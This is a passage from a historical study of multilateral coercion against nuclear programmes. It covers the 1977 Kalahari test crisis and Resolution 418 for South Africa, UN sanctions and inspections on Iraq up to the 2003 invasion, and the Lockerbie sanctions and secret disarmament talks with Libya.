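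*Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file, describes Britain and the United States planning parallel representations to Pretoria. France also threatened to withhold fuel for Koeberg, the nuclear power station it was supplying. On 18 August the American ambassador told the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that any further step towards a bomb would have the most serious consequences for relations, and that the Security Council might take up the matter at short notice. Botha denied everything and demanded proof, and the Americans offered him photographs.

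Vorster gave up the planned test within days. On 23 August Carter announced South Africa's assurances that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no tests would take place. Carter cared mainly about the last of these. He had written in the margin of a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans if that let them save face.

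Pretoria gave up little with this concession. Vorster had cancelled a "cold" test, one without the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear explosion. The CIA later estimated that South Africa had probably already built a complete test device except for that uranium, which it could not make in quantity before late 1978. Pauly writes that South Africa's leaders never intended to keep the pledges.

In an *Interagency Assessment* published by the State Department, American analysts wrote that they could see no threat strong enough to stop a South African test, and that threats would probably harden Pretoria's resolve. They hoped for a short delay at most, and only if American policy changed dramatically. Vorster cancelled the test without any such change, but the analysts were right that the programme would continue.

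Several governments pressured South Africa together, but they hardly formed a coercion coalition. The Soviet Union supplied intelligence and publicity, several Western governments made threats, and the United States did most of the bargaining. They made no common offer setting out what South Africa would gain by stopping.

### Resolution 418

The Security Council imposed its arms embargo on 4 November 1977, ten weeks after the pledges. Apartheid did more to bring it about than the Kalahari test site did. In September the activist Steve Biko died of injuries inflicted in police custody, and in October the government banned newspapers and black political organisations. Carter then backed a binding embargo to replace the voluntary one in place since 1963.

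All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for the embargo, according to the Council's voting record. Three years earlier the United States, Britain and France had vetoed a motion to remove South Africa from the UN, so the vote showed Pretoria that its usual protectors had changed their position. The members also included India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan, which would later build a bomb. Their presence made it easier for Pretoria to doubt that the embargo was based on a rule about nuclear weapons.

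The preamble of *Security Council resolution 418 (1977)* condemned South Africa's violence against its African population and its attacks on neighbouring states, and expressed grave concern that South Africa was on the threshold of producing nuclear weapons. The Council determined, under Chapter VII, that South Africa's acquisition of arms threatened international peace. It ordered all states to stop supplying the country with weapons, spare parts and licences to make them, and not to co-operate with it in any way in developing nuclear weapons.

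All of these orders were addressed to other governments. The operative paragraphs do not demand that South Africa sign the NPT, admit inspectors or end apartheid. The Council had found a legal basis that all its members could accept, but it had set no conditions for lifting the embargo.

The embargo's material effect was modest at first. *South Africa* (1977), from the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, noted that Pretoria had bought almost anything it needed despite the voluntary embargo. EBSCO's *United Nations Imposes an Arms Embargo on South Africa* notes that by 1977 the country could also make many of its own arms. The state arms company, Armscor, expanded to fill the gap.

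Israel was the most important supplier to ignore the ban, and its cabinet did not decide to stop signing new military contracts until 1987. The relationship began before the ban. A declassified South African military paper from 1975 recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Israeli Jericho missiles, and Liberman (2004) argues in *Israel and the South African Bomb* that the paper makes earlier reports of an Israeli offer more believable. Firms in other countries also seem to have helped. The historian Robin Möser, whom Pauly cites, found that Pretoria resisted inspections at a new enrichment plant partly because they would have revealed how much foreign technology it had bought.

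### How the pressure looked from Pretoria

South African leaders said they faced a "total onslaught", a campaign directed from Moscow that combined guerrilla war, sanctions, propaganda and unrest at home. The idea let them treat black protest as the work of foreign agents. It also suited the institutions that would lead the response. SAIIA's *The Rise of the South African Security Establishment*, written during apartheid, describes a "combative mentality" that turned many public questions into matters of security and gave the security services a larger say in policy.

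The fear had some basis. Cuban troops were in Angola, and the white government in neighbouring Rhodesia was close to falling. The Livermore analysts reported that the South African defence minister had said publicly that his country could count on no ally in war. In September 1977, before the Security Council voted, they judged that South Africa's sense of isolation had "never been so acute".

Diplomatic cables show how the Kalahari affair added to this pressure. The *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977), which the historian Anna-Mart van Wyk obtained from the foreign ministry's archive, reported on Carter's press conference. Pauly quotes another cable, sent on 31 August, in which the embassy warned that South Africa was more exposed than ever, that sanctions were closer, and that sympathisers in western Europe would now find it harder to resist them. The embassy also thought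 that American policy had gained a momentum that even Carter could hardly slow.

Some officials concluded that they had nothing left to lose by pursuing nuclear weapons. Neil Barnard argued in a 1977 policy paper that nuclear weapons would not necessarily isolate the country any further. Andre Buys, who later led Armscor's work on nuclear strategy, recalled thinking that if he had to take the punishment, he at least wanted to be guilty. The nuclear scientist Nic von Wielligh wrote that Resolution 418 made the government realize that it was on its own.

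South Africa's isolated government meant to use the bomb to frighten the United States into intervening on its behalf. A government with a dependable ally would have had little need for this. Nuclear Museum describes a three-phase plan in which South Africa would first deny the programme, then reveal it privately to a power such as the United States if a serious threat arose, and finally demonstrate a weapon openly if that failed. P. W. Botha, the defence minister who became prime minister in 1978 and later president, is said to have predicted that "the Yanks will come running".

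### Two demands that became one

The South African government faced demands to sign the NPT and to end apartheid, and came to believe that signing would bring no relief unless it also ended apartheid. This is an unusually clear case of Pauly's assurance dilemma. The belief was reasonable, since delegates in IAEA debates routinely began their remarks on South Africa's safeguards by condemning its racial policies.

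Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, tried to relax the pressure. He told Pik Botha that he would not insist on majority rule, and agreed to supply fuel for Koeberg in return for a promise to consult Washington before any test. But he stopped pressing South Africa to change its nuclear policy. In December 1982, South Africa completed its first bomb that an aircraft could deliver.

Congress then became the obstacle to a nuclear deal. In 1986 it overrode Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which banned nuclear trade until South Africa joined the NPT but tied wider sanctions relief to political reform. That year Pik Botha hinted that South Africa might join the treaty with reservations. An American envoy rejected the reservations and told him that broader sanctions would remain until apartheid changed.

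By then the pressure was costly. Creditors were calling in loans, and between 1975 and 1991 the economy grew by about 1.6 per cent a year while the population grew by 3 per cent. A cabinet committee reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985. It cancelled plans to produce plutonium and kept the 1979 limit of seven weapons, but it approved new facilities and did not consider signing the NPT.

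A threat with a simple way out worked better, though it produced only a statement. In 1987 the IAEA Board voted 22 to 12 to recommend suspending South Africa's membership. Before the agency's general conference could act, P. W. Botha announced that he was willing to negotiate about joining the NPT. The Soviet and American delegations cited his statement as a reason to wait, and South Africa kept its membership after giving up only its public refusal.

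### De Klerk's reversal

The military threat receded first, when South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement in December 1988 that provided for Namibia's independence and the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops. In Politicsweb's *2023 FW de Klerk Memorial Lecture*, an insider in the talks described how the negotiators linked independence to the withdrawal. He also quoted a colleague's view that failure there would have made it much harder for F. W. de Klerk to act boldly at home.

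De Klerk became president in September 1989, after P. W. Botha suffered a stroke. He told a small group of ministers and officials that he would restore the country's international standing by moving to full democracy and dismantling the bombs. At a cabinet retreat that December, he said the government could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but only amid sanctions, sabotage and terror.

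Technicians began dismantling the weapons in February 1990 and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July, the same day President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions in the Anti-Apartheid Act. Throughout, the government planned to admit that it had enriched uranium to weapons grade but to deny making weapons. Its officials had watched inspectors confront Iraq after the Gulf War and feared the same treatment. But the IAEA concentrated on accounting for the uranium and did not force the government to admit making weapons.

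De Klerk publicly admitted on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, 1993). He traced the bomb to a decision in 1974, when the government feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. He said that the Cuban build-up in Angola, South Africa's relative isolation and the knowledge that no one would help if it were attacked had strengthened the case for a deterrent. By 1989, he said, the weapons were superfluous and an obstacle to foreign relations.

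His account calls for some caution because he was addressing foreign governments whose trust he wanted. He left out the white leaders' reluctance to let a black-majority government inherit the bomb, which many historians consider an important motive. He also said that South Africa had never co-operated with another country on nuclear weapons, which is hard to accept without qualification given the evidence of its dealings with Israel.

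### Did isolation feed the programme?

The embargo did not start South Africa's nuclear weapons program. Vorster had chosen a deterrent three years before it, and P. W. Botha had requested guidelines for producing nuclear weapons in July 1977, before Brezhnev wrote to Carter. If isolation played a part at that stage, it came mainly from the loss of American support in Angola rather than from punishment by a coalition.

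Isolation may still have influenced what Pretoria did with its new capability. After the Kalahari crisis, Buys asked P. W. Botha whether he wanted actual weapons or only proof that South Africa could make them, and Botha chose weapons. He approved the production guidelines in April 1978, five months after the embargo. The *Fiche du document numéro 21036*, an account of the programme on the France Génocide Tutsi website, links that year's formal decision to the Cuban presence, the coming change of government in Rhodesia and the "fears of encirclement" that these increased.

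Much of the testimony for this view comes from people who built the bomb and had reason to blame outsiders. The cables and Barnard's paper are better evidence because they date from 1977, but they record what officials expected, not how Botha decided. American pressure eased during Reagan's first term, yet the arsenal kept growing while Cuban troops remained in Angola, which also counts against a strong version of the argument.

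Some of the evidence that isolation later made the bomb a burden comes from inside the government. In September 1988, before the Angolan settlement and a year before de Klerk took office, the foreign ministry argued in a memo that the deterrent had brought more pressure and condemnation, and recommended signing the NPT. Armscor and the atomic energy corporation disagreed, and the ministry's view prevailed only after the leadership changed.

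*Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) counts South Africa among the countries where multilateral sanctions paired with incentives advanced security goals. That overstates the effect of the sanctions if it means that they led directly to disarmament. Bush told de Klerk in 1990 that relief under the Anti-Apartheid Act had five conditions, all concerning political reform. When South African officials met the American, British and Soviet governments about the NPT in December 1989, those governments could offer little while apartheid remained, so giving up the bomb became valuable once de Klerk had decided to give up apartheid too.

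Liberman interviewed dozens of South African policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001) and found partial support for explanations based on security, bureaucratic interests and international pressure. He considered the security case for building the weapons weak because the threat was remote and the bombs had limited use. VeSPoTec's *Disarmament dividend* (2025), a summary of Möser's recent work, attributes disarmament to moral conviction, domestic politics and a more favourable international setting.

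The Livermore analysts had suggested in 1977 that reducing the South African government's fear was probably the only sure way to prevent a nuclear test. In 1988 the Cuban withdrawal did much to reduce that fear, though it came from a settlement about Angola and Namibia, not an agreement on nuclear weapons.

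## Iraq: sanctions and inspections under the Security Council, 1990–2003

The Security Council specified conditions for lifting its sanctions on Iraq, which it had not done for its arms embargo on South Africa. For several years, Iraqi leaders thought they might meet the conditions.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, in Resolution 661, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and cut off its access to money abroad. Iraq was unusually exposed to such a ban because it depended on oil exports and, according to Pauly's chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

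The embargo did not get Iraq out of Kuwait. In October 1990 Saddam Hussein told a Soviet visitor that the American siege would continue whether he withdrew or not. In November the Council passed Resolution 678, which authorised the use of force by states helping Kuwait, and early in 1991 an American-led coalition drove his army out. Coalition bombers also wrecked Iraq's nuclear facilities, where scientists had orders to build a bomb within six months.

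### The terms of the cease-fire

*Resolution 687* (1991), which the UN Security Council passed on 3 April, required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to give up everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and declare what it had within fifteen days. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

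The Council kept the sanctions in force, and gave each part of them a different exit.

| Sanction | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil (paragraph 22) | The Council approves a fund to compensate victims of the invasion and agrees that Iraq has disarmed |
| Ban on selling goods to Iraq, except food and medicine (paragraph 21) | The Council reviews the ban every sixty days in the light of Iraq's "policies and practices" |
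| Ban on selling arms to Iraq (paragraph 24) | The Council decides to end it |

Paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 mattered most to the Iraqi government, because it promised the return of oil income in exchange for disarmament and little else. Paragraph 21 was much vaguer, and the United States could use it to object to almost anything Saddam Hussein did. Any permanent member of the Council could also veto the lifting of sanctions under either paragraph.

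### What the inspectors found

Iraqi weapons scientists advised declaring everything at once, but Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, ordered them to declare only what outsiders already knew. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020), each new admission then exposed an earlier lie and made sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial also prevented relief.

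Iraq's deception began to fail within weeks. In a 2023 lecture, Braut-Hegghammer describes how inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that could only have been for a nuclear weapons programme. In September 1991 Iraqi officials held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park to stop it from leaving with documents about the programme.

By then Saddam had ordered Kamil to destroy large stocks of undeclared weapons in secret. Nobody from the UN watched, and the Iraqis kept few records, so they could never fully prove what they had done. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, later compared the damage from this decision to that of invading Kuwait.

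The inspectors still achieved a lot. Lopez and Cortright (2004), two American scholars of sanctions, report that UNSCOM disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tons of the chemicals used to make it. It accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 known Scud missiles and, in 1996, demolished the main biological weapons plant. The IAEA dismantled a nuclear programme that its own inspectors had missed before the 1991 war, and in 1997 reported no sign that any weapon-usable material remained.

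After Iraq's early lies, the CIA concluded in October 1991 that Iraq was hiding things more to preserve its options for the future than from fear of exposing its past. Braut-Hegghammer considers that judgement sensible at the time, but says Western officials never seriously revisited it as Iraq disclosed more. In 1992 the inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was mostly accounting.

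### The promise of relief

In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, and hoped for immediate sanctions relief. Russia and France proposed a Council statement that would at least take note of this step, but the United States and Britain blocked it. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, told the Iraqis that relief would be all or nothing.

In October 1994 Saddam moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions. Recordings of his meetings show that he was counting on disagreement among the Security Council's permanent members. The coalition held together and he backed down.

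Those differences also gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. In May 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, argued that Iraq should admit to a biological weapons programme because France and Russia could not defend it while its account had such a large gap. In July Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, and some Council members began to discuss sanctions relief.

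Kamil fled to Jordan the following month. The Iraqi government did not know what he would reveal, so it moved its hidden documents to his chicken farm and steered the inspectors there. In 1995 this persuaded Western analysts that Iraq was even better at deception than they had thought. After the 2003 invasion, the CIA concluded that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

The United States wanted more than disarmament from the start. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (Helfont, 2021) reports that American and British diplomats were already calling for Saddam's removal by June 1991, though no resolution required it. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and looked forward to a successor government. Ekéus called her speech a blow in his memoir because the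 link between disarmament and sanctions relief had been his best argument in Baghdad (Responsible Statecraft, 2023). In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official policy in the Iraq Liberation Act.

The assurance dilemma was acute here because the United States, the main source of the threat, could also veto sanctions relief, and it wanted something that no Iraqi government would concede. France and Russia wanted less from Iraq and might have made the promise of relief more believable, but they could not deliver relief without American consent. Pauly finds that many of Saddam's advisers had given up on relief by the end of 1995. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the Iraqis lost hope after Albright's speech, and was surprised that their hope had lasted so long.

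Saddam repeatedly told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. Just before the final break, he assured his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". The inspectors left in December, shortly before four days of American and British bombing.

### How support wore away

By the summer of 1991 Iraq could generate only a quarter of its pre-war electricity, and raw sewage ran through the streets of some cities. The UN's envoy, Sadruddin Aga Khan, proposed letting Iraq sell oil to rebuild. The money would pass through American banks, and monitors would track the goods. Most Council members liked the plan and Iraq had agreed to it, but the United States blocked it because it would have helped Saddam restore his authority.

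The Council offered to let the UN manage Iraq's oil sales and buy humanitarian supplies. Saddam refused this for almost five years as an insult to Iraq's sovereignty. Helfont holds him responsible for much of the suffering under sanctions, but thinks Washington badly underestimated the political effect of that suffering. The regime's agents spread reports of hungry and sick children through charities, journalists and political parties abroad, often hiding their own role.

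Campaigners and officials used very different figures for the deaths. In 1991 a Harvard team predicted that at least 170,000 children under five would die of disease unless conditions improved greatly. In a 1996 television interview, Albright was asked about half a million dead children and replied that the price was worth it, a remark she later regretted. Other critics spoke of a million dead. *Sanctions on Iraq*, by Rubin, a critic of the anti-sanctions campaign, traces that number to the Iraqi government. Cortright preferred an estimate of 350,000 children under five, according to a hostile letter in The Nation's *Killing Sanctions in Iraq*.

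Later research discredited the evidence behind some of these numbers. Helfont reports that the regime had manipulated international surveys to make the suffering look worse than it was. Any total that relies on those surveys is therefore unreliable, including Lopez and Cortright's claim that hundreds of thousands of children died preventable deaths. The hardship was real, as UN teams had seen in 1991. The higher figures still reduced the coalition's legitimacy, because governments and voters believed them at the time.

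Saddam accepted a revised scheme, the Oil-for-Food Programme, in 1996. Iraq sold 64.2 billion dollars' worth of oil through it, and buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Conditions for civilians began to improve, but Iraqi officials demanded kickbacks and smuggled oil outside the programme. American government auditors estimated that the kickbacks and smuggling brought in 10.1 billion dollars between 1997 and 2002. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Syria was the main route for illicit imports from late 2000, and that Iraqi front companies arranged to buy 1.2 billion dollars' worth of banned arms from a Syrian supplier.

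Iraq also gave vouchers for profitable oil purchases to leading French and Russian politicians, according to RFE/RL's account of the postwar American investigation. But the French and Russian governments had other reasons for their dissent. President Jacques Chirac thought punishment let Saddam play the martyr and tighten his hold on the country. In Russia, nationalist and communist politicians attacked Boris Yeltsin for abandoning an old ally. China had pressed for easier sanctions since 1991, long before the oil scheme existed.

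By 1996 the military side of the coalition was weakening too. France began to withdraw from the patrols that enforced no-fly zones over Iraq, and Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia refused to let the United States use their bases for a strike. Russia recalled its ambassador from Washington over the 1998 bombing.

The United States regained some support in the Security Council by seeking narrower sanctions. In May 2002 the Council approved "smart" sanctions, which freed most civilian trade but kept controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. Washington also released Russian, Chinese and French contracts that it had been holding up.

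### Resolution 1441 and the second resolution

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush began to press for Saddam's removal, by force if necessary. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in material breach of its obligations, demanded a new weapons declaration and gave inspectors access to all sites and to Iraqi scientists. The Council also offered Iraq a final opportunity to comply, warned of serious consequences and agreed to meet again if inspectors reported obstruction.

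The inspectors returned in November 2002. They found missiles that could fly 30 kilometres beyond the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy them. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Iraqi officials had by then suggested ways to settle the remaining questions. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, thought these could have worked within months, but the Pentagon did not want to keep its troops waiting in the desert through the summer.

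The United States, Britain and Spain asked the Council for a second resolution to clear the way for war. France said it would veto one, and the sponsors also could not find the nine votes needed to pass it. They withdrew the draft on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later. British, Australian and Polish troops took part, but Canada stayed out. No Arab army joined, although Egyptian, Syrian and Saudi forces had fought in the 1991 coalition.

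The American and British governments argued that they already had authority to use force. They said the Council had authorised force in 1990 and had only suspended that authority when it made the cease-fire depend on disarmament. Iraq's material breach, which the Council declared in 2002, had in their view revived the authority. They had relied on much the same reasoning for the 1998 bombing, and the White House (2004) was still citing the breach more than a year after the invasion.

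Opponents replied that the 1990 authorisation was for freeing Kuwait. They noted that the cease-fire had taken effect once Iraq accepted its terms, as the Security Council's president confirmed by letter in April 1991, and that the last paragraph of Resolution 687 left any further steps to the Council. They also pointed out that the American ambassador had told the Council in November 2002 that Resolution 1441 contained no automatic trigger for force. But he had added that the resolution did not stop any state from defending itself against Iraq.

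The dispute is over whether the states that fought the 1991 war could decide for themselves that Iraq had ended the cease-fire, or whether only the Council could. No international court has ruled on it. Seeking a second resolution hurt the American and British case politically, because many governments took it as a sign that the first was not enough.

### What the captured records show

Besides the recordings of Saddam's meetings, American forces captured the regime's files and many of its officials. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, found no stockpiles. Its findings, published in 2004, became known as the Duelfer report after its leader, Charles Duelfer, who had been Ekéus's deputy. Saddam had at first expected sanctions to last three years at most, and many officials believed that he meant to resume weapons work once they ended. The evidence for that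 plan is mainly what people around him inferred. Ja'far Dhia Ja'far, a senior nuclear scientist, also expected weapons work to resume, but said that he never heard Saddam say so outright and that the only preparation was keeping the scientists together.

*Regime Strategic Intent*, the investigators' chapter on Saddam's aims, names Iran as his main reason for wanting such weapons again. Others went further and argued that he left doubt about his arsenal to deter Iran. Braut-Hegghammer points out that UN inspectors suggested this explanation as early as 1992, and that some of them later worked on the post-war investigation. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the Iraqi records.

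Early in 2002, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American accusations. Objections in their correspondence were that publication would expose former suppliers, break non-proliferation rules and reveal what Iraq's missiles could do. Concern about Iran is therefore a better explanation for why Saddam valued these weapons than for why he failed to prove they were gone.

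By 2003 senior officials had ordered their staff to cooperate, but some disobeyed. A few hid documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for a new government. The regime also told its staff never to mention nerve gas, for fear of being quoted, and inspectors suspected that the regime was cleaning up evidence. That February an Iraqi official told Blix that war was coming whatever either of them did.

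He was probably right. Pauly cites Bush's private remark in March 2003 that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country. But historians still disagree about Bush's reasons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into those who think he mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If fear of weapons was the main cause, as Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, more convincing proof of disarmament might have mattered. But Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 had made complete proof impossible.

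### The argument that sanctions worked

Lopez and Cortright argue that sanctions and inspections together disarmed Iraq and kept it disarmed. They cite American estimates that Iraq spent more than $15 billion on its armed forces in 1989, but under $1.4 billion in each year of the following decade. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 ships in ten years, and several governments intercepted missile parts and other banned goods. Lopez and Cortright also credit the sanctions with getting Iraq to accept monitoring in 1993. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the combination was very effective, apart from the enormous human suffering it caused.

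Cortright and Lopez had called for suspending the sanctions in *End UN Sanctions Against Iraq* (1999), writing that the sanctions had achieved all they could and that the harm to Iraqis and the UN far outweighed the remaining gains. The reforms of 2002 and the failure to find stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003 gave them good reason to change their minds, but the 1999 article shows how little support the sanctions had before the reforms.

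Military defeat also accounts for part of the success. Paul attributes Iraq's compliance largely to the terms that the victors imposed in 1991, and Saddam ordered the secret destruction only three months after the cease-fire resolution, when a new attack still seemed possible. After Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981, by contrast, Saddam gave the nuclear programme more resources and hid it better. But Israel had bombed one site, while the coalition had destroyed much of his army, so comparing the two cases cannot show that the number of countries made the difference.

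For four years after 1998, Iraq was under sanctions but had no inspectors, and it still did not rebuild its weapons. When scientists proposed new projects, officials turned them down because UN resolutions forbade them and Iraq risked punishment. This threat seems to have deterred Iraq, though Saddam also had reason to wait. The Duelfer investigators judged that the sanctions were close to collapse in practice by the end of 1999, and in July 2001 British intelligence reported that Saddam thought his position was the strongest since the Gulf War. With trade recovering and the Council divided, he had less reason for a desperate gamble than in 1994.

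The sanctions did more to limit Iraq's weapons than to settle the conflict over them. Lopez and Cortright blame the Bush administration for abandoning a system that was working. But American officials could not easily recognise its success, because they treated each Iraqi admission as proof of further lies and had few reliable sources once the inspectors left. Blix wrote afterwards that the world had disarmed Iraq without knowing it.

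## Libya: UN sanctions, a negotiated disarmament and its aftermath, 1992–2011

In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear programme. American officials presented this as a result of the war, but foreign pressure on Libya had begun decades earlier, mostly over terrorism.

Muammar Qaddafi, who took power in 1969, began seeking nuclear weapons the following year. According to Pauly's chapter *They Will Laugh at Us*, he initially wanted prestige among Arab states and a counter to Israel's arsenal. President Reagan banned imports of Libyan oil and froze Libyan assets. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub, he bombed Libya, hitting one of Qaddafi's homes.

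A senior Libyan official told Braut-Hegghammer that the 1986 American air raid had strengthened the regime's commitment to the nuclear programme, and Qaddafi began to describe the bomb as protection against American attack. Jentleson and Whytock add in *Who "Won" Libya?* that the raid strengthened Qaddafi against rivals within his government. European allies gave Reagan little support, and Italy's share of Libya's oil sales rose from 19 to 33 per cent between 1980 and 1987.

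### Lockerbie and the UN sanctions

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Nine months later another destroyed a French airliner over Niger, killing 171. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. The two governments demanded that Libya surrender the suspects, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and stop supporting terrorism, but made no demands about nuclear weapons.

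The UN Security Council endorsed these demands unanimously in January 1992. *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd 2005) reports that the sponsors had waited for Cuba and Yemen to leave the Council so that nobody would vote against them. Libya did not comply, and on 31 March *Security Council resolution 748* (1992) passed with ten votes, while China, India, Morocco, Zimbabwe and Cape Verde abstained. The resolution banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country, and required governments to reduce the staff at Libyan diplomatic missions. In November 1993 Resolution 883 froze some Libyan funds abroad and banned the sale of certain oil equipment to Libya.

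Neither resolution banned the sale of Libyan oil, because several European countries depended on it. Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya. Even so, Libya's exports fell by 11 per cent in 1992 and 24 per cent in 1993.

Officials told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had offered to discuss giving up its nuclear programme before the sanctions began, and that the cool American response suggested it would get nothing in return. After the Lockerbie charges, Libya's leaders also feared that Washington and its allies would try to overthrow the regime, and the Council's involvement did not reassure them. In 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear work and turned to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

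Researchers disagree about whether that fear was still justified. Jentleson and Whytock think the United States had given up on overthrowing Qaddafi by 1991, because the Lockerbie demands would have left him in power. Pauly dates the change to 1998. In both accounts, Washington turned down Libya's approaches in 1992, partly because the victims' families opposed any deal before a trial, so Libya had little evidence that American aims had changed.

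### How African states broke the flight ban

Libya presented itself as the defender of international law. It took the United States and Britain to the International Court of Justice under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft that lets a state prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. In February 1998 the Court agreed to hear the case. At a Security Council debate the next month, speakers called the sanctions collective punishment of the Libyan people, according to the United Nations' *Council Asked to Suspend Sanctions Pending World Court Ruling* (1998).

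Libya had tested the flight ban in 1995 by flying pilgrims to Mecca without permission, and a few other flights followed. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity (OAU) decided that its members would stop obeying both resolutions from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. *The Crisis Between the Great Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (1998), the OAU's decision, also ended members' compliance with the restrictions on religious travel at once. In September planes from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic landed in Tripoli. The flights carried no significant banned cargo, but they showed that a large group of states no longer accepted the Council's orders.

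In late August 1998 the United States and Britain gave way and proposed trying the two Libyans accused of the Lockerbie bombing in the Netherlands, before Scottish judges and under Scottish law. American officials had rejected nearly the same plan in 1994, when Libya advertised it in newspapers. Qaddafi suspected a trap, so the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, passed on assurances that the trial would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. The court convicted one of them in 2001, and in August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the victims' families 2.7 billion dollars.

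Hurd argues that the United States and Britain compromised to protect the Council's authority, which would have suffered if states had kept ignoring its sanctions. Sanctions also tend to weaken over time whatever the target says, and Libya helped friendly states, reportedly paying Gambia's overdue UN contributions before a Gambian plane broke the ban. But the American and British offer came two months after the OAU set its deadline, which supports Hurd's view that the defiance mattered. Drezner had expected international organisations to keep coalition members from deserting. The UN did this for several years, but then the OAU organised the desertion.

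### Secret talks on weapons

The United States kept its own sanctions and tied them to Libya's weapons programmes. In Pauly's view, separating the penalties let Libya settle Lockerbie without first resolving every other dispute.

American, British and Libyan officials began secret talks in May 1999, and the Saudi ambassador to Washington hosted some of the sessions at his homes. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because they saw no imminent weapons threat. They suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of leaks during the presidential election.

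Libya's foreign minister recalled that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Qaddafi did not give them up. This more believable threat did not stop the programme. At around the same time, Libya paid Khan between 100 and 200 million dollars for a complete uranium-enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that concentrate the type of uranium used in bombs.

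Early in 2003 Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons. The talks began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi feared that a confession would give Washington a reason to attack. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister.

Bush gave the negotiations to the CIA and kept them secret from officials who might wreck them, including John Bolton, the State Department's hard-line arms control chief. The negotiators also hid the talks from Israel. Before the first meeting, in a Geneva hotel, a British officer steered the Libyans to another floor because a former Israeli prime minister had walked in to breakfast.

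### The BBC China and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The CIA had sources inside Khan's network and learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In October 2003 American and British officers had the ship searched at the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers whose paperwork listed "used machine parts". Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, kept it secret and had their negotiators show the evidence to Libya's intelligence chief.

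Within two weeks Libya let in a team of American and British experts, but its officials still claimed their nuclear work was peaceful. In November the CIA played them a recording of Khan discussing the programme with its Libyan director. On a second visit in December, Libya handed over designs for a warhead. Saif al-Islam later said the discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that London and Washington were not looking for a pretext for war.

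Pauly links the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, as do Jentleson and Whytock. The United States launched this informal network in May 2003 to stop shipments of weapons and related equipment. Some American officials later said the operation had been separate from it. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters. Members agree to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, to board ships flying their own flags, and to consider letting other members board those ships.

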